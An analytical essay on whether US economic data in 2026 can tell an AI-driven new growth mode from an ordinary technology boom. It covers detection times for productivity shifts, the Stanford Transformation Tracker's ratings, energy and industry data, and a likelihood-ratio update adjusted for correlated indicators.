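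Faster coding produces a smaller speed-up in overall AI progress. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post, estimates that making engineering 1.6 times as fast speeds up overall progress by only 15% to 20%. The effect is smaller because engineering is only part of researchers' work, their work is one input to better algorithms alongside experiments, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress.

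People's own estimates of their productivity are also weak evidence. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, who said that AI had tripled their speed but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. In an earlier review of a risk report by Anthropic, METR (2026) thought the company's staff survey was weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Using the threefold speed estimate to measure research effort would overstate AI's contribution even if every respondent answered honestly.

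### What official statistics record

US national accounts count research and development as investment. Statisticians value research that a company does for its own use mainly by what it costs, because it isn't sold and so has no market price. The resulting figures measure research spending but don't separate work done by AI from work done by people.

Suppose a drug company spends $80 million on scientists and $20 million on AI. The next year it spends $60 million on scientists, whose pay hasn't changed, and $40 million on AI, whose price has halved. It now employs a quarter fewer scientists and uses four times as much AI. Its research effort has risen by about 24%, according to the research-effort formula in logarithms, using each input's average share of spending over the two years, while its total research spending is still $100 million.

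Statisticians could detect the increase by adjusting for prices only if they knew how much of the spending went to AI and had a suitable price index for it. Cunningham and colleagues point out that no existing index fits AI research, because the price of computing falls quickly while wages don't.

The National Science Foundation's survey of business research counts research employees, who are all people. If AI replaced a tenth of them without reducing output, the survey would show the same fall in employment as if companies had cut their research by a tenth. The survey also asks how much research is about artificial intelligence, but that figure would include a person's work on a new chatbot and exclude an AI agent's work on a new battery.

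Investment in software and equipment is no better a guide to AI's share of research effort. The national accounts treat software that a company buys or writes as investment, including much of the work of developing software for sale, but they usually count a monthly payment for an AI service as a running cost. The same server can also run experiments, AI researchers and customers' chatbots, but the accounts record only its purchase.

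### Data that laboratories could publish

Laboratories already hold most of the missing figures. Cunningham and colleagues list what the laboratories could publish, and these are the most important items for research effort.

| Quantity | What outsiders know | What laboratories could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | Estimates from 3-fold to 10-fold growth a year, with little data on training computing since 2024 | Computing used to train each new model |
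| Human researchers | Total staff grew two- to threefold a year | Researchers and engineers separately, by seniority |
| Computing for experiments | About 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, with the rest going to final training runs | Spending over time, by area of research |
| AI used as a researcher | Almost nothing about its share of spending | Spending over time, by type of work |
| Total research spending | A few estimates from company filings | Yearly totals, with a price index for the inputs |

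Cunningham and colleagues also ask for the share of technical advances that AI produces. The share would be most useful broken down by type, since AI might find most of the small savings in computing but few of the new methods. To learn how badly a shortage of computing would hold back automated research, a laboratory could ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

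None of these figures would directly measure how much a better model adds to research, so Cunningham and colleagues recommend randomized trials. A laboratory could give a new model to randomly chosen teams a few weeks before the others got it. If the new model scored five points higher than the old one, research effort in those teams would have to be a little more than twice that in the other teams to reach the threshold of 15% per point.

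## How long each change would take to detect in national accounts

A new growth mode could begin years before national accounts showed it clearly. The main reason is that quarterly growth varies so much that economists need many quarters of data to detect a small change in its average. Statistical agencies also publish their figures late and then revise them.

### The publication calendar

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) produces US GDP figures, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) combines them with its own data on hours worked to calculate productivity.

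| Series | First figure | Main revisions |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | About 1 month after the quarter ends | After 2 and 3 months, then every September |
| Gross domestic income | About 2 months, or 3 for a fourth quarter | A few months later, then every September |
| Labor productivity and the labor share | Within 40 days | About 30 days later, again about 60 days after that, and whenever BEA revises output |
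| TFP by major industry | Nearly 11 months after the year ends | In later annual releases |
| Fixed assets (the stock of capital) | About 9 months after the year ends | In later annual releases |
| Survey of business research | More than 18 months after the year ends | In later surveys |

BEA also carries out a comprehensive revision about every five years, which can change definitions and revise data going back decades. The TFP entry refers to the *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries News Release*, in which BLS published results for 2025 on November 20, 2026. BLS usually publishes a preliminary TFP figure for the whole private business sector in the spring.

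Quarterly figures can come out quickly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published productivity for the third quarter of 2026 on November 5, 36 days after the quarter ended, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). A year earlier, a government shutdown delayed the releases. BEA (2025) canceled its first estimate of third-quarter GDP and did not publish an initial figure until December 23. BLS published productivity on January 8, 100 days after the quarter ended.

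### How much the figures change

*Revisions to Gross Domestic Product, Gross Domestic Income, and Their Major Components* (Fixler, de Francisco and Schaaf, 2024) compared BEA's early estimates for 1999 to 2022 with its latest ones. The first estimate of a quarter's annualized real GDP growth differed from the latest by an average of 1.21 percentage points in either direction. The third estimate, published two months after the first, differed by 1.19 points, so it was barely more accurate. The three estimates for the first quarter of 2026 were 2.0%, 1.6% and 2.1%, according to BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026).

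First estimates are much less reliable for some components that matter for AI. Estimates of growth in business structures, which include data centers, were off by an average of 8.3 percentage points, and those for equipment and intellectual property by 4.7. Revisions to income also tend to be larger than revisions to GDP, so recent readings of the labor share are less certain.

According to BLS's *Sources and footnotes for tables*, the third estimate of quarterly productivity growth has fallen between 1.1 percentage points below and 1.4 points above the first about 80% of the time. The figures keep changing after that. Glaser, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *How large are long-term revisions to estimates of U.S. labor productivity growth?*, tracked the estimates for each quarter from 2000 to 2015 over five years, after which further revisions were negligible. The average change, ignoring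 direction, was 1.6 points.

Averaging many quarters partly cancels out upward and downward revisions, but in this period revisions were downward on average. The estimate of average productivity growth was 2.18% a year when first published and 1.86% five years later. If revisions still tend downward, comparing new figures for recent quarters with fully revised figures for the past will show a false acceleration of about a third of a percentage point.

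### The number of quarters needed

Suppose economists use a one-sided 5% test, which gives a false alarm 5% of the time if growth hasn't changed. Suppose they also want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of noticing a change that is real. If quarterly growth has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and its average rises by $\delta$, they need

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.842)\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

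quarters of data after the rise. Averaging $n$ quarters shrinks the noise to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. To pass the test, average growth has to exceed the old rate by 1.645 times that amount. The extra 0.842 makes it pass 80% of the time instead of half the time.

Three points is a reasonable value for $\sigma$ when growth is annualized. Glaser and colleagues report 2.4 points for productivity growth as first published and 2.9 after five years of revisions. In *Tracking the New Economy* (2003), Kahn and Rich found 4.2 points for 1948 to 1973, 3.0 for 1974 to 1995 and 2.5 from 1996 on. If $\sigma$ is 2.5 points, a one-point rise would take 39 quarters to detect, instead of the 56 in the table.

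| Lasting rise in growth | Quarters needed | If noise carries over between quarters | If the start date is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 223 | 334 | 420 |
| 1 point | 56 | 83 | 105 |
| 2 points | 14 | 21 | 26 |
| 3 points | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| 5 points | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The "quarters needed" column assumes that growth jumps to its new rate all at once, that economists know when the jump occurred and what the old rate was, and that each quarter's noise is independent of the last. Noise can carry over because recessions and recoveries push growth in one direction for several quarters. The next column assumes a correlation of 0.2 between one quarter's noise and the next, which multiplies the required time by (1 + 0.2)/(1 − 0.2), or 1.5. Some errors reduce the required time because they cancel out. If BEA overstates output in one quarter only, growth looks too high in that quarter and too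 low in the next.

If economists don't know when growth changed, they have to test several possible dates, and each test adds another chance of a false alarm. The last column allows for ten dates by setting the false-alarm rate for each at 0.5%. This is somewhat too strict, because the ten tests use mostly the same data. Rerunning a test after every new data release also adds chances of a false alarm.

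The assumption that economists know the old growth rate matters most for small changes. If they had to estimate it from the 60 quarters before the change, detecting a one-point rise would take more than 700 quarters, while detecting a three-point rise would still take only about seven.

In a new growth mode, growth would keep rising for years, so a steady climb is more realistic than a single jump. Suppose growth climbs by one point a year, or $b = 0.25$ points a quarter, and economists fit a straight line to the growth rates. If they have to estimate the starting level as well as the slope, they need enough quarters to satisfy

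$$\frac{n(n^2-1)}{12} = \left(\frac{2.487\,\sigma}{b}\right)^2$$

With $\sigma$ at 3, detecting the rise in growth takes about 22 quarters, by which time growth has risen by 5.5 points. If analysts already know the starting growth rate, they need about 14 quarters.

### Detecting a boom before it fades

The same test applies to the boom and the accelerating economy compared earlier. Growth in the boom peaks at 3.8% in year 7, while growth in the accelerating economy starts at 2% and doubles every five years. Suppose hours worked are constant, so these are also growth rates of output per hour, and economists know the shape of the path they are looking for.

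Detecting the acceleration would take about 25 quarters, by which time growth would be 4.8%. Detecting the boom would take about 32 quarters, and it would then be a year past its peak. Telling the two paths apart would take about 36 quarters, or nine years, because their growth rates are so similar in the early years. By then, the accelerating economy would be growing by 7% a year and the boom economy by 3.6%. All three times are optimistic, because in practice nobody would know the shape of the growth path in advance.

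### When economists recognized the boom of the 1990s

US productivity growth rose by about 1.3 points after 1995. The formula gives 33 quarters to detect an increase of that size, or 23 if the noise is 2.5 points. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) collects forecasts of long-run productivity growth made at the start of each year.

| Forecaster | 1995 | 1997 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2004 |
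|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.8% | 2.3% | 2.7% | 2.2% |
| Council of Economic Advisers | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 2.0% | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 1.6% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.6% |

Forecasters made their largest upward revisions at the start of 2000, about 16 quarters after the acceleration began. By then, the statistical test would have had a slightly better than even chance of detecting the acceleration.

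Forecasters saw signs of faster growth in the late 1990s but took them for temporary. Krane (2003) found that early-year forecasts of GDP growth were 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points too low from 1996 to 1999. Forecasters raised their long-run growth estimates around the turn of the millennium, shortly before the economy weakened. Early data also understated the acceleration. BEA's third estimate put GDP growth during 1996 at 3.1%, but by 2002 the agency had revised the figure to 4.1%.

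Edge and colleagues found that a simple rule describes forecasters' behavior. Each year, they moved their estimate of long-run growth about 11.5% of the way toward the latest year's growth. At that pace, forecasters take almost six years to recognize half of a permanent change. If growth climbed by one point a year for five years, the rule would raise their estimate by only 1.5 points. Forecasters would probably abandon the rule after several surprises that large, but the rule explains why they might react slowly at first.

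Growth accounting gave economists another way to judge whether the improvement would last. In 2000, Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh, and separately Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, traced much of the acceleration to information technology. Oliner and Sichel attributed about two thirds of the acceleration to the production and use of computers and related equipment. Finding a cause made it more plausible that the faster growth was not just luck, but it didn't show how long that growth would continue.

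Robert Gordon disagreed, attributing about half of the acceleration to the business cycle and much of the rest to the technology industry. Nordhaus (2002) summarizes him as arguing that productivity hadn't rebounded outside the computer industry, after corrections for computers, the cycle and changes in measurement. Gordon's estimate of trend growth still rose from 1.85% in 1999 to 2.5% in 2003, partly because BEA had changed its methods.

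The 2001 recession largely settled whether the rise in productivity growth was cyclical, because growth held up when a purely cyclical gain should have disappeared. Productivity growth slowed again around 2004, only about three years after economists had agreed that it was faster.

### Using wages and consumption

Kahn and Rich looked for a quicker way to detect a change in trend growth. In standard growth theory, output per hour, real pay per hour and consumption per hour worked all grow at the same long-run rate. Each has short-term movements of its own, so a change that appears in all three is more likely to be a change in the trend. Consumption is useful because people tend to base their spending on income they expect to last.

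Their statistical model assumes that the economy switches between high-growth and low-growth states, which they later estimated at 2.9% and 1.3% a year. It uses hours worked to filter out the business cycle and then calculates the probability that the economy is in each state. With data on productivity and hours alone, the probability of high growth was still only about 50% in 2002. When pay and consumption were added, the probability was already above 90% using data through the first quarter of 1999.

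That test used revised data, which nobody had at the time. Kahn and Rich, in *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* (2006), repeated it with the figures available each August. The probability of high growth rose clearly in 1998 and was close to its final value by 1999, so the method would have detected the change six to 18 months before most forecasters did. The method was also prone to false alarms. In the original study, the probability of a return to high growth reached 72% in 1977, 82% in 1986 and 67% in 1992, but growth stayed low each time.

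The method might fail in a new growth mode because it assumes that pay keeps pace with output per hour. If machines replaced workers, pay could lag far behind, and the slow pay growth would lead the model to underestimate productivity growth. Something similar could already be happening on a small scale, since real hourly pay grew only about half as fast as output per hour over the year to the third quarter of 2026. Consumption would still be a useful signal if the owners of the machines spent their gains. But a model with only two states, at 1.3% and 2.9%, would need a third state to detect growth of 8%.

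Financial markets don't clearly give an earlier signal. When Kahn and Rich added share prices to their model, its assessments became more volatile and no more useful. Bond yields could also respond slowly. In a simulation by Edge and colleagues, long-term real interest rates rise only gradually because people at first assume that faster productivity growth is temporary.

### The slowdown after 2004

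For about a year from mid-2005, Kahn and Rich's model indicated an increasing risk of low productivity growth because real pay was rising slowly. BLS then revised pay growth upward, and the warning disappeared. In November 2006, the model put the probability of low growth below 5% and forecast growth of almost 3% a year over the next decade. Productivity grew by 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2016, so the earlier warning had been correct and better data had made the model less accurate.

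The slowdown was about 1.5 points, so the formula implies that detecting it would take about 25 quarters, or until early 2011. The 2008–2009 recession made the trend even harder to see, because productivity growth swings widely when firms cut jobs and then rehire. By 2013, Oliner, Sichel and David Byrne were treating 2004 as the end of the computer-era resurgence.

The slowdown of the early 1970s followed a similar course. The Council of Economic Advisers forecast trend productivity growth of 2.8% in 1970 and gradually lowered its forecast to 1.5% by 1979. According to Edge and colleagues, economists needed about five years to recognize the slowdown's full size. These episodes suggest that the formula gives roughly the right order of magnitude for a change of one or two percentage points.

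### Detection times for each sign

The table applies the same test to each sign, using the two growth paths from the earlier comparison. Detection times run from the start of the boom or acceleration and include publication lags. The calculations assume that two thirds of the extra growth in output per hour comes from TFP and, for the capital-output ratio, that saving stays at 20% of output. Noise figures marked "Assumed" are the author's rough values, not published measurements.

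| Sign | Official series | Lag | Noise | Detection under a boom (author's estimate) | Detection under a new mode (author's estimate) | Faster substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per hour | BLS labor productivity | Up to 40 days | 3 points a quarter, annualized | 8 years | 6 years, or 9 to rule out a boom | GDP estimates made during the quarter |
| TFP growth | BLS annual TFP | Up to 11 months | 1.5 points a year (assumed) | Possibly never | 9 years | San Francisco Fed's quarterly measure |
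| Labor share | BLS labor share | Up to 40 days | 1 point a year (assumed) | No distinctive fall expected | 2 years after the share starts falling 2 points a year faster than before | Company accounts and payroll data |
| Capital-output ratio | BEA fixed assets and GDP | 9 months | 2% a year (assumed) | Change too small to detect | 9 years | None |
| AI investment | BEA business investment, with no AI category | 1 month | Average revision of 3.3 points in annualized growth | Within a year | Within a year | Company filings |
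| Real interest rates | Treasury yields, outside the national accounts | 1 day | 1 point a year (assumed) | Possibly never | Within months of a rise to 7% or 8%, if one happens | Already a market measure |
| Cost of AI work | None | None | Unknown | Prices: months. Effective cost: unknown | Prices: months. Effective cost: unknown | Price lists and tests on real tasks |
| AI's share of research effort | Business research survey, which doesn't separate AI's work | Over 18 months | Unknown | Not detectable | Not detectable | Data from AI laboratories |

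Investment and AI prices would change quickly enough to detect within a year in either a technology boom or a new growth mode. The signs that distinguish the two more clearly tend to take longer to detect because they depend on how the whole economy responds. AI's role in research could be an exception if laboratories published more data. METR needed about a year of new data to estimate how much faster Anthropic's models were improving, while the official research survey for that year will come out long afterward.

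Most of the faster substitutes shorten only the publication lag. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's GDPNow model updates its estimate of GDP growth as monthly data come in. The bank's *Latest Third-Quarter GDP Growth Estimate* (2026) put third-quarter growth at 4.6% as of August 26, about two months before BEA published its first figure. Getting the last quarter two months early helps little if an economist needs six years of data to identify a new trend.

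### Why a large acceleration would be much easier to see

The time needed to detect a lasting rise in growth falls with the square of its size. A rise of 10 percentage points would usually be detectable in a single quarter. One quarter wouldn't be convincing, though, because output can rebound sharply after a slump, as it did in the third quarter of 2020, when US GDP grew at an annualized rate of more than 30% after the first pandemic lockdowns. Two or three such quarters with no preceding slump would be hard to explain as noise or a recovery. Even with publication lags, economists would know within a year that something extraordinary was happening.

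An acceleration that starts modestly could take much longer to detect. In the earlier example, productivity growth starts doubling every five years at the end of 2022. By the third quarter of 2026, a test designed to detect exactly that path would have only a 19% chance of doing so. The chance wouldn't reach 80% until 2030, when growth would be just over 4%. Finding nothing in the data so far would be only weak evidence against such an acceleration, since the test has an 81% chance of finding nothing if the acceleration is under way and a 95% chance if it isn't.

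## What the indicators show together in 2026

By late 2026, US investment in AI was very high, real yields had risen and labor's share of income was near its record low, while output and productivity were growing at ordinary rates. Each of these readings has several possible causes, and so far even the combination fits the early years of a technology boom and of a new growth mode about equally well.

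### Combinations that each view predicts

A new growth mode would eventually raise real yields, lower the labor share and speed up productivity growth. Government deficits can raise real yields, but they don't lower the labor share. Higher markups lower the labor share without making the economy grow faster. Releasing hoarded labor raises productivity growth, but only for a year or two. If these three causes were unrelated and each had a 20% chance of producing its reading, all three readings would appear together only 0.8% of the time.

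| Stage | Technology boom | New growth mode |
|---|---|---|
| Early: companies build capacity | Investment surges and AI prices plunge. Productivity growth stays near its trend. | The same, though AI's share of research effort may already be rising fast. |
| Midway: AI spreads through the economy | Productivity growth peaks at 3.5% or less. Investment levels off. The labor share falls little, or mainly in a few industries. | Output growth passes 4% and keeps rising. Investment grows with it. Real yields may reach 7% or 8%. The labor share falls in most industries, perhaps after a delay. |
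| Late | Growth returns to about 2%. Companies cut investment to replacement levels. | Growth passes 10%. The capital-output ratio falls by half or more. Energy use grows rapidly. Labor's share is usually small. |

The two views start to differ in the midway row. A boom could produce almost any one of that row's new-mode readings for a while, but it could hardly produce output growth above 4% and rising for several years, together with growing investment and a falling labor share across most industries. The US data for 2026 still belong in the early row.

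### The Transformation Tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's Transformation Tracker is the most systematic attempt to follow several indicators at once. It rates 12 US series by how far each has moved in the direction explosive growth would push it. The lab chose direct measures of economic impact over signs that would appear sooner but are more speculative, and it uses many series so that no single one has too much influence.

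The tracker keeps three of Nordhaus's six tests: productivity growth, the capital share and the share of information capital, which it splits into three series. The lab dropped the elasticity of substitution because timely and consistent estimates are hard to maintain and interpret, and the capital-output ratio because its direction is ambiguous. It also dropped productivity growth that official accounts miss, because regular estimates are hard to find, but it plans to add that test later using GDP-B, its own project for measuring benefits that GDP leaves out.

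| Indicator | Source of the test | Rating, July 1, 2026 | Lab's observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Added | Neutral | Near its historical average |
| TFP growth | Nordhaus | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Labor productivity growth | Added | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Added | Mild | High, but not decisively outside its past range |
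| Capital share of income | Nordhaus | Strong | Old upward trend continues |
| Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | Added | Neutral | Flat or slightly falling |
| Network-adjusted capital share, highest sector | Added | Neutral | Flat and below its earlier peak |
| Information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment | Nordhaus | Mild | Back to levels of the early 2000s |
| Software as a share of software and R&D capital | Nordhaus | Mild | Rising since the pandemic |
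| Software and R&D as a share of business capital | Nordhaus | Strong | Old upward trend continues |
| Growth in primary energy use | Added | Neutral | Near its historical average |
| Growth in electricity generation | Added | Mild | Slightly above its historical average |

The lab gave two strong ratings, four mild and six neutral, and sees no decisive evidence of transformation. It describes the tracker as monthly, but the July 1 ratings were still the latest on its site in late August.

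The lab launched the first version, the Takeoff Tracker, in June 2026. It used the same 12 indicators and method but rated real interest rates neutral, so its totals were two strong ratings, three mild and seven neutral. The lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) gives the same totals for May. Real yields have climbed further since July, so the interest rate rating could rise again even if expectations about AI stay the same.

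The new name came with a broader target. The first version tracked explosive growth in which production shifts mainly to capital. The July version tracks any technology-driven change at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution and much faster. Its main example is growth that no longer depends on labor. The indicators still suit the older definition better. For instance, if automated research caused the change, the capital share might not respond until late. The first version also warned that its indicators were "not necessarily proof" of coming explosive growth. The July version omits this warning, but it still applies.

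### How the tracker assigns its ratings

The lab first converts each share $s$ to $\ln[s/(1-s)]$, which has no upper or lower limit, so that a statistical model can't predict a share above 100%. It leaves growth rates as they are. It then fits a straight line to each series, usually from 1997 to 2019:

$$x_t = a + bt + u_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the indicator at time $t$, $a$ and $b$ set the line's level and slope, and $u_t$ is the distance from the line. In the model, these distances can persist from one period to the next, because a series above its trend this year will often be above it next year too.

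Twenty-odd years of data can't determine the line exactly, so the lab uses the fitted model to generate an artificial history with random fluctuations, fits a new line to that history, and simulates what might have happened after 2019. The lab repeats this many times to get a range of outcomes that reflects both ordinary fluctuations and uncertainty about the line.

The simulations after 2019 start from the line's value in 2010 and assume that the series would have fluctuated around that level ever since, rather than continuing the old trend. The lab compares the latest one-year average with the simulated range. A reading at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence, one from the 80th up to the 95th as mild evidence, and one at or below the 20th as contradictory. Readings between the 20th and 80th percentiles are neutral.

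The lab gives two reasons for using the 2010 level. First, a series with a falling trend should have to recover before it counts as evidence. Information-processing equipment, for example, fell as a share of business equipment from 2000 to 2015. If the comparison were with a continued fall, a share that merely stopped falling would look like a surprise. Second, the lab wants a persistent trend or a lasting gain to count as evidence in itself.

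The first reason is sound, but the second largely explains the two strong ratings. Suppose that the capital share rises by 0.2 percentage points a year, its pace after 1990 in Nordhaus's data, and typically deviates from its trend by 1.5 points. By 2026, it would be 3.2 points above its 2010 level, at about the 98th percentile of the simulated range. It would earn a strong rating even though its trend had not changed since the 1990s. Measured against that trend extended to 2026, it would be at the 50th percentile.

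A persistent rise in the capital share is some evidence of a new growth mode, because it could be the slow early part of the curve in Nordhaus's model. But a technology boom on top of the old trend would produce the same rise. Also rating the capital share against an extension of that trend would help readers distinguish a continued rise from an acceleration.

### How surprising six elevated readings are

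Six of the 12 series received a mild or strong rating. If every series had only fluctuated around its 2010 level, each would have had a 20% chance of such a rating, so two or three would have received one by chance. If the series were also independent, six or more would have done so about 2% of the time.

However, many of the indicators move together. Output growth, labor productivity growth and TFP growth are all calculated from the same output figures. Software is part of two of the information-capital series, and a new data center adds to both information-processing equipment and electricity use. If the 12 indicators were six pairs of identical series, the chance of six or more elevated ratings would be about 10%. The two strong ratings also reflect old trends. Four of the other ten series are elevated, which would happen by chance about 12% of the time even if the series were independent.

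Another problem with the capital series is that the tracker values equipment and software at current prices, so their shares can rise just because prices do. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), reports that data center demand has pushed up memory chip prices and that software prices have also risen. Capital stock figures are also published so late that the July ratings could use them only through 2024, before the investment surge of 2025 and 2026. The ratings for these series will probably rise once the data include that surge, as either view would predict.

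Even a clear break from trend wouldn't identify AI as its cause, because the tracker tests only whether a series is unusual. Its design also makes it slow to detect an acceleration, because it omits the effective cost of AI labor and AI's share of research effort, where one might appear first. Still, the series that measure the outcome directly, growth in output and productivity, are all neutral. Philip Trammell, a member of the lab's team, commented on the tracker's first version, saying that the macroeconomic data contained little evidence of a rapid wave of automation.

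### Energy and electricity

Energy figures have an advantage over most of the tracker's other series because they count physical units and so don't need to be adjusted for price changes. The lab expects explosive growth to use a great deal of energy even if computing becomes much more efficient, because the economy would have many more machines to power.

The tracker uses growth in electricity generation and in primary energy, which is energy from all sources before conversion into electricity. The November edition of the US Energy Information Administration's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecasts that US power plants will generate a record of almost 4,390 billion kilowatt-hours in 2026, 2.7% more than in 2025. The agency attributes the increase to commercial customers and a hot summer, and it expects growth to slow to 1.2% in 2027.

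The commercial sector includes data centers, offices, shops and hospitals. In the agency's September forecast, which Utility Dive reported, total electricity consumption grows by 2% in 2026, and the commercial sector accounts for 63% of the increase. Data centers could therefore add at most about 1.3 percentage points to that growth if other commercial customers use no less than before.

Total energy use looks even more ordinary. Americans used 96 quadrillion British thermal units in 2025, 2% more than in 2024 but below the 2007 record of 99 quadrillion (EIA, 2026). In the first three months of 2026, they used 0.9% less than a year earlier, according to EIA's monthly figures.

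If output grew by 20% a year and the energy needed per unit of output fell by 5% a year, energy use would grow by 14% a year and double in a little over five years. Growth of 2% or 3% in energy use is far below that, but it would be normal for the early years of a new growth mode, when the fast-growing sector is still small.

Other causes can push these figures in either direction. In the October edition of its outlook, the EIA describes severe disruption to Middle Eastern oil exports and expects crude oil to average $96 a barrel in 2026, up from $69 in 2025. Expensive oil discourages energy use, which could hide some of the growth from data centers. A shortage of power plants or grid connections could also hold down electricity generation even if demand rises sharply. Prices would then be a better sign of demand, but they also have several causes. The agency expects wholesale electricity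 prices to be 11% higher in 2026, mainly because of extreme weather.

### Productivity in industries more and less exposed to AI

If AI is raising productivity, the gains should appear first in the industries whose work it can do. Soto and colleagues sorted industries into three groups in their July 2026 Federal Reserve note.

| Exposure to AI | Industries |
|---|---|
| High | Information, finance, professional and business services |
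| Medium | Wholesale and retail trade, manufacturing, education and health services |
| Low | Utilities, construction, leisure and hospitality, transportation and warehousing |

For each group they calculated growth in inflation-adjusted output per hour worked by all employees. Productivity has grown faster in the highly exposed group, but it also did so before generative AI, and the trends in all three groups have stayed fairly consistent over time. The higher growth rate alone is therefore not evidence of an effect from AI. A widening gap between the groups' growth rates would be better evidence.

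Experiments may find large gains that don't appear in these figures because most of them measure a task, such as how quickly a programmer produces code. A firm may gain much less if testing the code or persuading customers to buy the product takes as long as before. Soto and colleagues add that surveys find shallow use of AI even where many firms have adopted it.

A more recent comparison does show a widening gap in productivity growth between one industry and the whole economy. Output per worker in the information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centers, rose by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2% in the whole economy, according to FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). The averages since 2010 were 7.7% and 1.2%, so the gap grew from 6.5 percentage points to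 11.5.

This is a large change, but it covers a single year and a sector with 1.8% of employment. If the sector produces about 5% of GDP, its extra six points of growth added about 0.3 points to economy-wide productivity growth. Some of the gain may have come from extra equipment, since a new data center adds a lot of output but few workers.

*Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* uses a statistical model to try to isolate AI's effect. In the model's main version, AI raises productivity and saves inputs, but the results are less robust under different assumptions about when AI became widespread. Carollo and colleagues, relying mostly on evidence available in June, think that AI has had a small effect on total productivity growth and that the recent pickup mostly reflects earlier causes.

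Employment data also show narrow effects and ordinary totals. In the payroll records of 25,000 firms that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab follows, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has grown by 1.1% a year since November 2022, compared with 2.0% in the least exposed. Among workers aged 22 to 25, who made up 7.4% of employment in the sample, it has shrunk by 3.8% a year in the most exposed occupations and grown by 2.0% in the least exposed. Economists dispute the cause, and the lab cites one study that attributes the fall in junior hiring to remote work. The BEA study, by contrast, associates AI with a shift toward younger workers.

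### The Federal Reserve's order of events

Soto and colleagues expect AI's effects to arrive in the order that economists associate with general-purpose technologies. AI systems first become more capable and cheaper to use, then firms invest in them and adopt them, and productivity and employment across the economy change only after that. By July 2026, capabilities were advancing quickly, investment was booming and adoption was rising, but broad changes in productivity and employment had not appeared, so they judged that the economy was in a buildout phase.

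That judgment fits the data well, but it is little help in predicting what comes next, because a new growth mode would begin with the same steps. Soto and colleagues list three developments that might signal a broader change: a lasting shift in employment among exposed groups, productivity gains that accompany the capital spending, and a widening productivity gap between more and less exposed industries. All three would show that AI was affecting the economy, but an ordinary boom could also produce them.

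Rapid productivity gains in the *less* exposed industries would do more to distinguish the two views. If highly exposed industries produce a third of output and their productivity grows by 10% a year, while other industries' productivity grows by 1%, total productivity grows by only 4%. For growth to stay far above that, the other industries would have to speed up too. In a new growth mode, the gap between the two groups might widen during the first years and narrow again as automation reached the rest of the economy.

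### Updating on four readings

The table gives illustrative probabilities for four readings from late 2026. The productivity figures come from the earlier test for growth that doubles every five years, and the others are rough guesses.

| Reading | Probability under a new growth mode | Probability under a technology boom | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI investment above 2% of GDP | 95% | 80% | 1.19 |
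| Ten-year real yield near 3% | 60% | 40% | 1.50 |
| Labor share near its record low | 60% | 45% | 1.33 |
| No detectable acceleration in productivity | 81% | 95% | 0.85 |

Someone who starts with a 10% probability of a new growth mode has prior odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. Multiplying by all four ratios gives

$$0.111 \times 1.19 \times 1.50 \times 1.33 \times 0.85 \approx 0.225$$

Odds of 0.225 correspond to a probability of 18%. But the readings aren't independent, because the data-center boom affects at least three of them. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) explains that investment in data centers pushes interest rates up, although weaker housing investment is offsetting the effect for now. The boom also raises profits at companies that sell chips and computing, and Carollo and colleagues find that it has raised prices enough to increase headline inflation.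 Higher profits and higher prices can both lower the labor share.

Once we know that investment is high, then, high yields are less surprising under a technology boom than the table implies. Suppose that among booms with heavy investment, the chance of a real yield near 3% is 48% instead of 40%, and that the corresponding figure under a new mode is 62%. The ratio for yields falls from 1.50 to 1.29. Suppose also that once we know about both investment and yields, the chance of a labor share near its record low is 55% under a boom and 62% under a new mode. Its ratio falls from 1.33 to 1.13. The calculation becomes

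$$0.111 \times 1.19 \times 1.29 \times 1.13 \times 0.85 \approx 0.164$$

That is a probability of 14%. Treating the readings as independent doubled the update, from four percentage points to eight. Someone who thinks deficits explain the yields and ordinary price increases explain the labor share would set both of those ratios to 1 and end up back at about 10%.

The exaggeration grows quickly with the number of indicators. If someone gave each of the tracker's six elevated series a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and multiplied them all, a 10% probability would rise to 56%. If the six series reflected only two separate developments, the right answer would be 20%. Both figures leave out the six neutral series, some of which should lower the probability.
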